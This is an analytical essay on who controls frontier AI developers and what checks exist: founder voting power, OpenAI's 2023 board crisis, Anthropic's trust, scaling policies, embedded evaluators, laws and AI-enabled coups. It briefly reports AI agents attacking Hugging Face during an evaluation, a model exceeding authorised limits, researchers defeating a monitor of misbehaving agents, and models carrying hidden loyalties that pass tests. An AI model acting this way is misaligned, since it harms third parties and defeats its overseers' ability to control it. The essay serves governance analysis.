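Google's founders together hold a majority of the shareholder votes and leave daily decisions to others. Sundar Pichai runs the company and Demis Hassabis runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but neither has enough votes to protect his own job. DeepSeek is a private Chinese company that grew out of Liang's hedge fund. No outside shareholder can easily stop him, though the Chinese government can. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so neither Liang nor the government can recall a model after its release.

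### The removal of Sam Altman

The main test of whether a board can remove an AI leader who has no such votes came at OpenAI in 2023. Its non-profit board then controlled a for-profit business whose investors elected no directors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The directors had the legal power to do all this without anyone's permission.

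Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and so did Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

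After Altman was dismissed, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned five days after losing his job. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes Sam Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity. The board had the power to decide who ran OpenAI, but little of the company would have remained if the staff had left. OpenAI could have replaced a single researcher, but Microsoft's offer of jobs gave hundreds of employees somewhere to go together, which made their threat to resign believable. Staff and investors could therefore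 veto the board's decision, even though no legal document gave them that power.

Money was probably part of the reason, since employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that the dismissal put at risk. Many may also have trusted Altman more than directors who would not explain themselves. Either motive could have led an employee to sign, so it is impossible to tell from the letter how much each mattered.

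Later evidence has revealed more about the directors' reasons but has not settled whether they were right. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman. In a 2025 deposition for that case, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, much of it based on material from Murati. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgement.

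Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them, as Gioino reports. The jury ruled against Musk on his claims on 18 May, but it did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

Gioino also describes a paper by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, which argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman is still in charge, while the directors and several researchers who were most concerned about safety have left. Fried thinks overall safety has probably suffered, but that is hard to judge because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the directors had never acted.

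Fried and Reiter found an earlier example at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever responded by giving the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with directors of this kind, the third being Anthropic. That record is too short to prove that such arrangements always fail, but it suggests that legal authority is fragile when the people who supply the money or the labour oppose its use.

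### OpenAI's new rules

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The old non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the new company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. But the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

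The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. It also allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and bars the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from sitting on the company's board.

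Blocking a release is easier than dismissing a chief executive, because employees are less likely to resign over a delayed model than over losing a leader they admire. But this check is weakened by the overlap between the two boards. When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, though one of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year.

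Fried says that Altman selected the current board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to him. If that is accurate, the eight directors provide much less protection than eight independent judges would. However, outsiders may be missing some resistance, since a director could privately persuade Altman to change a plan.

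The state attorneys general are harder for Altman to influence because he does not choose them. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its exclusive right to appoint directors. It must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The first report was due soon after Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reviewed the company's compliance in September. If the agreement makes it difficult to sell shares to the public, Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen it.

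None of these terms removes what defeated the directors in 2023. Employees can still threaten to follow a chief executive out of the door.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law permits the company's directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement described the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect most of the board over time.

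Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust did not become a majority of the board until April 2026, according to a forum comment by Kingston, a business ethics professor. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, as an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports the same limit in the 2026 prospectus. The trust would have to elect directors willing to dismiss them, and replace any who refused.

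Anthropic's founders strengthened their position when the company sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote, while the trust holds one that elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The founders own only about 10 percent of the company between them (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Each also has 1.6 percent of the votes through ordinary holdings (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so if they all agreed they would cast about 61 percent.

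Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control the special share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario's legal position is therefore much weaker than Musk's or Zuckerberg's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* makes the same contrast with SpaceX, but also describes the founders as close-knit. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. Daniela is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. She also sits on its nominations and governance committee, under an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

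Control could narrow as founders leave. If four of the seven left, the other three would keep the whole 50.1 percent, and two of them could normally decide how to vote it. If each founder independently had a 20 percent chance of supporting a reckless choice of directors, a majority would support it 3 percent of the time with seven founders and 10 percent with three. Both figures are probably too low, because people who have worked together for years are unlikely to be that independent. The special share lapses if the number of founders stays below three for 90 days and a further 450 days then pass. Other events can also end it, such as the closure of the company through which the founders hold it.

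Investors may have a way to abolish the trust. Before the listing, Fried and Reiter described a rule that let a large enough majority of investors end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried likes this "kill switch" because it discourages the trustees from going too far. But a trust that backs down whenever investors object would offer little protection when safety costs them the most. If the founders' new votes count towards that majority, investors could not reach it without the founders' support, and the trust's survival would depend on the people it is supposed to check.

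### Who made the decisions of 2026

Several AI companies held something back in 2026, which could be evidence that their internal checks work. It depends on who made the decisions.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

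These accounts attribute the decisions to OpenAI without naming Altman, the safety committee or anyone else. If the committee ordered a halt against Altman's wishes, the 2025 rules passed an important test. If Altman ordered it, the public was relying on his judgement, and he might be able to reverse the decision as easily as he made it. Engineers might also have stopped a run because it was unsafe to continue, and got their managers' approval afterwards.

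Anthropic announced in August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It too presented this as a company decision. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. The delay may not have been his idea, but because of his votes, it could last only as long as he allowed it.

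The same is true of any decision made by someone under a controlling founder. Even if a safety team has delayed dozens of releases without interference, the founder can still overrule its next decision to delay one.

### Heads of government

In September 2026 President Trump rejected guardrails for AI, writing that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

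A US president does not have the same authority over AI as over nuclear weapons. He can direct federal agencies, restrict exports and decide what the government buys, but he needs Congress to pass new laws, and courts can block his orders. He has more power to prevent regulation than to impose it, because he can veto bills. Even a strong president offers little protection unless he is willing to stop the companies, because otherwise the decision stays with them. Trump did sign a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies that month. But a president with excellent judgement could still be succeeded by someone without it.

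Much less is known about Xi Jinping's role in decisions about AI. In April 2025 he led a Politburo meeting on AI, where he called for Chinese self-reliance and for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Liang attended a meeting Xi held with business leaders earlier that year. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to hold talks on AI.

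These events show that Xi takes an interest in AI and sets the general direction. Chinese regulators can also keep a chatbot off the domestic market. Outsiders do not know whether Xi rules on particular models, or whether anyone would tell him that a project he favoured was too dangerous. He may not need to rule on particular models if officials act on their guesses about what he wants.

### The dispute over legitimacy

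AI leaders publicly agree that people like them should not decide everyone's future. In an interview reported in *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026), Altman warned that a few companies or people could end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say. He thinks fear of the technology could contribute to this, because frightened people may trade liberty for safety. Wheatley takes this as a criticism of Amodei, who wants more government regulation.

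Altman's concern is reasonable, since a licensing system could protect the companies that already have licences. But spreading the technology can worsen the unilateralist's curse.

Amodei says he wants "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. He told CBS that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company, and suggested some form of joint oversight by several elected governments. He expects such oversight to take years. Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI industry, notes he has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. On that timetable, the most important decisions might be made before the oversight exists.

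Obsolete's more basic objection is that no one voted to build this technology. Anthropic once worked with a non-profit to ask around 1,000 Americans what principles its AI should follow, but it did not ask whether the AI should exist, and it could decide what to do with the answers. In Obsolete's account, Amodei chose to gamble with other people's lives while believing that AI might cause human extinction. It asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

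Democracies rarely vote on inventions in advance, and legislatures could have restricted AI at any time. That gives American companies a weak form of permission, though hardly any from people in other countries. *Obsolete* confidently predicts that the public would vote against building AI that replaces workers. The polls are less clear, and the result could depend on how the ballot described the choice.

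Some opponents have gone to court instead. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A court could penalize a founder whom no shareholder can outvote, though usually after the founder has made the decision.

The companies also disagree about whether humans should keep all of this power. Mills (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* a common view inside Anthropic that people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei has said society will want to turn over "life-critical" decisions, much as it might prefer self-driving cars once they are safer than human drivers. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, have spoken against giving up human control.

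Amodei denies wanting to surrender free will, and has said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His rivals also have a commercial reason to make Anthropic's views sound alarming. Still, if a few executives handed over major decisions for everyone, that might be impossible to reverse, whereas a person can stop using a self-driving car.

### Protection from investors

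Founders have a serious argument for keeping control. Shareholders who want quick profits might dismiss a chief executive for delaying a dangerous model, but they could not dismiss a founder who can outvote them. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that lowered the value of their shares. After the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

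He had already argued in September that slowing down for even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as Moran reports. A chief executive whom shareholders could easily remove might have found it harder to say this two months before selling them shares.

But the same votes also protect a careless founder when investors want more caution. The Straits Times notes that Meta resisted for years when shareholder activists raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Zuckerberg's control had shielded the company from the activists' pressure.

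Founders are also investors, and each of Anthropic's founders had a stake worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which reduces their personal reason to hurry, but each would still keep about $4 billion.

Money could also limit how long the founders can pause work on stronger models, even though no shareholder could vote them out. By The Tech Portal's figures, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. Its cash and short-term investments in September, plus the money from the listing and a private share sale, come to roughly $237 billion. It could also keep selling its existing models during a pause. The company can therefore afford to pause for several months, but after several years it might need a new model to pay for the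 computers.

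## Checks on individual control of AI

Shareholders cannot stop a founder who outvotes them, but company rules, outside inspectors and governments sometimes can. How much protection each check gives depends on whether it can stop a decision or only report it, who appoints the people doing the checking, whether the person being checked can remove or rewrite it, and whether it acts before an AI system is released or only after harm has occurred.

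### Safety policies that companies write for themselves

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company voluntarily promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, says that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

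Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation in its announcement. The company often could not tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low. But passing did not prove the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had done less about safety than the company had hoped. One company might also be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cited describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

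The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace of development and the world may become less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

These are good reasons to doubt that a pause by Anthropic alone would make everyone safer. Dropping the promise to pause was also more honest than keeping it in name only, which Anthropic could have done by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. But such a promise matters only when the company would lose a lot by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached.

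Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless. That last view goes too far, because a policy the company can change can still organise the work of people who want to follow it. But it gives outsiders little protection if the company no longer wants to follow it.

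Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

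Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer works at the company the chief executive runs, so the officer's veto may be a weak check on the chief executive.

If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the risk report too. An extra veto makes sense here because outsiders can hardly check such a claim. But the officer also interprets the policy, and could conclude that the case doesn't depend heavily on that claim.

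Amodei cannot rewrite the policy alone, because the board must approve changes after consulting the trust. But changing it has been easy in practice. The policy had four versions in its first 29 months, and Anthropic then issued five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though some of the edits were minor.

Employees may be a stronger check than the policy itself. In 2023, OpenAI's directors fired chief executive Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to quit. Anthropic says it will show unredacted risk reports to most of its staff, accept anonymous complaints about breaches, and not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. In March 2026 it added more ways to report a possible breach.

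### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check whether a company follows its own rules only if they can see what happens inside it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse in its questions to reveal much about the overall risk.

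This criticism was useful, but it could not stop a model's release. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive a risk report after the chief executive approves it, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days. The policy requires this review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

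Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But a bank supervisor's agency can order the bank to change its practices, while an embedded evaluator has to persuade the company or the public.

The evaluators' access varies a great deal. The terms below come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published in October, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which covers the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November.

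| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people have access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
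| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a broader study still under discussion |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, over six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
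| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what the company removed. These terms match Amodei's pledge much more closely than OpenAI's terms match Altman's. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's evaluators work on short projects, cannot read the staff's internal messages, and are not assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called its agreements a retreat. The published terms support their complaint, though the researchers may bear a grudge. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the White House accord, and it may still widen access after they end.

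Outside researchers can find problems even with limited access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to spot misbehaving agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

But none of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator finds 80 percent of serious problems and publishes 90 percent of what it finds, and the company fixes half of the published problems. The company then fixes 36 percent of all serious problems. That share would rise to only 40 percent if the evaluator published everything it found, but to 80 percent if it could halt a release until the company fixed those problems. An evaluator with that power could also delay a safe model by mistake.

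The companies also choose their own evaluators. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Anthropic, however, named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business. Even if Accenture's staff are honest, the firm could lose money if its findings upset Anthropic.

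### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of protection: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how auditors should test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

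Progress since then has mostly been in setting dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees would "aim" to meet by the same date.

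A board committee is least useful where one person controls the board. Zuckerberg and Musk, for example, could replace a committee that became inconvenient. Before the accord, OpenAI already had a safety committee that could halt a release. The new arrangement makes the most difference at companies where directors can defy the chief executive but have not been getting independent information about safety.

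The government can also look at some models before the public does, but only if the companies agree. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers for a month of access before they publish an advanced model. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also describes this arrangement as voluntary. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around February 2027.

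### Laws on frontier AI

Laws are harder for a founder to change than company policies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth $2 trillion. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits, which could make it harder for a company to publish a good plan and then ignore it.

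The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gained stronger powers in August 2026. It can demand information about general-purpose AI models, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. American founders cannot appoint or dismiss the commissioners. But a European ban would not stop a company from using the model in its own laboratory or selling it in the United States, and the Commission cannot recall weights the company has already published.

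Any law that concentrates on AI products leaves a serious gap, because companies also use models internally. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents happened during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, which shows that a model can cause damage before anyone has decided to release it. A founder might also keep the most powerful models private for years.

In June 2026, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a stronger American system of checks on AI. The Decoder reports that he wanted outsiders to test models for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

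In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would also require embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI generally. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes a broad federal law that would cancel the states' rules.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A company in the lead could benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. But Amodei's plan is more than self-regulation, because an agency could block Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'. The plan shouldn't be rejected just because a founder proposed it, but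 someone other than Amodei should decide the details.

Aviation also shows how a company can capture its regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would be tempted to rely on companies in the same way, since they employ many of the people who understand the technology best. It could resist by paying its own experts well, limiting their moves straight into jobs at the companies, and publishing their disagreements. These measures would make capture less likely, but the president might still appoint an agency head who did not intend to block anything.

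### When the head of government is the danger

A regulator strong enough to stop a founder would also be useful to a president who wanted personal control over AI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a head of state, a military officer or a company's leaders could use advanced AI to seize power illegally.

Plots to seize power have usually needed many people's cooperation. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, plotters would not need to persuade people in those jobs to take part.

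Replacing people with AI also makes refusals less independent. Suppose a plot needs ten military units, and each has a 30 percent chance of refusing. All ten would obey only 2.8 percent of the time if they decided independently, but 70 percent of the time if copies of one AI model controlled them all and made the same choice. Using copies of a well-designed model would make it very hard to corrupt the units one at a time, but anyone who could retrain the model might remove all the refusals at once.

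Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a person or small group might use AI to take power. A president could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. Someone at an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but later helped that person take power. If that model then helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. A small group could also keep exclusive access to the best systems and use them for hacking or military planning before anyone else had comparable systems.

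One safeguard is to share authority over the most powerful systems. No one could change a system's basic instructions or use it for especially dangerous work alone, and more than one organisation would have access to comparable AI. A government could, for example, give its courts and legislature AI as capable as the president's. Secure records of who gave which instructions would help other officials notice attempts to bypass the rules.

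Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applies this idea to companies. It recommends that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers restrict the ability of all insiders, even the chief executive, to get around the rules on using it. This is advice for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unless others do. Anthropic itself plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders.

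Another safeguard is to audit models for hidden loyalties. Auditors would need to inspect the training data and code as well as talk to the finished model, because a model trained to hide its loyalty might pass every conversation test. Apollo's work at OpenAI, where it looks for models that secretly work against their developers, is a partial step. But a hidden loyalty could come from the head of the company, so auditors would also need to ask who authorised each unusual change in training.

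Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to break the law for anyone, including the head of state. Such systems would face some of the same problems as the officers who handle nuclear orders. The president's lawyers might declare an order legal, and the law is often vague in an emergency. But officials could test an AI system in advance on thousands of imaginary orders, which they cannot do with generals. Unlike an officer, the system would have no career to protect, but its reliability would depend on its training and on the people who could change it.

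These safeguards would be much easier to introduce before a leader has a motive to resist them. Ideally, a legislature would adopt them before anyone knows which president or founder will later want to remove them.

### Agreements between countries

Checks in one country do little to restrain founders and rulers elsewhere. Amodei proposes that AI companies in democracies coordinate first, with their governments' help, and that the United States then seek an agreement with China.

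So far the two governments have agreed to talks on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not let either government inspect a laboratory or stop a release in the other country.

A broader agreement looks difficult. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The restrictions could give American companies time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to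 think that "pacing" would keep it behind.

Several states could instead govern the most dangerous AI together. They might run a shared project, or set up an inspectorate that checked large data centres and left development to separate companies. In 1946 the United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy, the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. A country with a lead in AI would face similar suspicion if it proposed such a plan today.

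A joint body's rules for approving decisions would matter as much as its membership. If any member could halt a training run and every member had to agree to a release, no single ruler could force a dangerous model on the others. But the body might also block useful models, and a frustrated member could leave and build its own. If the head of the body could act alone, the arrangement would replace many national risks with a single international risk and increase the danger of political lock-in.

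### Delay, rivals and fewer hands

The harm from delay is easy to exaggerate when a check takes only a few weeks. In the earlier release example, a year's delay reduced the gain by a tenth. On those numbers, a month of testing with no false alarms is worthwhile if it catches just 1.5 percent of the bad technologies. A check lasting the 90 days in the earlier draft of Trump's order would have to catch 4.5 percent. But even a month's delay could do great harm if defenders needed the model to repair software that criminals were already attacking, so an agency might let them use it under supervision while the tests continued.

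Delay can also help a rival that has no such checks. Evaluators inside every company would reduce this problem, because each founder could see whether the others were slowing down. Without them, a founder can always claim that somebody else is cheating. According to Outlook India, Musk suggested that research would probably continue but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but a few insiders would still control the most powerful systems.

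Proposals to merge the leading projects have the same problem. A merger weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also removes competitors who could resist an attempt to seize power. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each leader has a 20 percent chance of approving a reckless release and a 2 percent chance of trying to seize power. An attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time if rival projects can resist it and 80 percent if there are none.

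| Arrangement | Chance of a reckless release | Chance that someone seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| Five rival projects with one leader each | 67% | 1.0% |
| One project with one leader | 20% | 1.6% |
| One project in which three of five leaders must agree | 5.8% | 0.006% |

Merging the projects under one leader makes a reckless release less likely but a seizure of power more likely. The increase in seizure risk depends on how much rivals would help to stop an attempt. If an attempt within a single project worked only 40 percent of the time, the chance of a successful seizure would be 0.8 percent, slightly lower than with five projects. The shared project in the last row makes both outcomes much less likely, but only if the five leaders judge independently.
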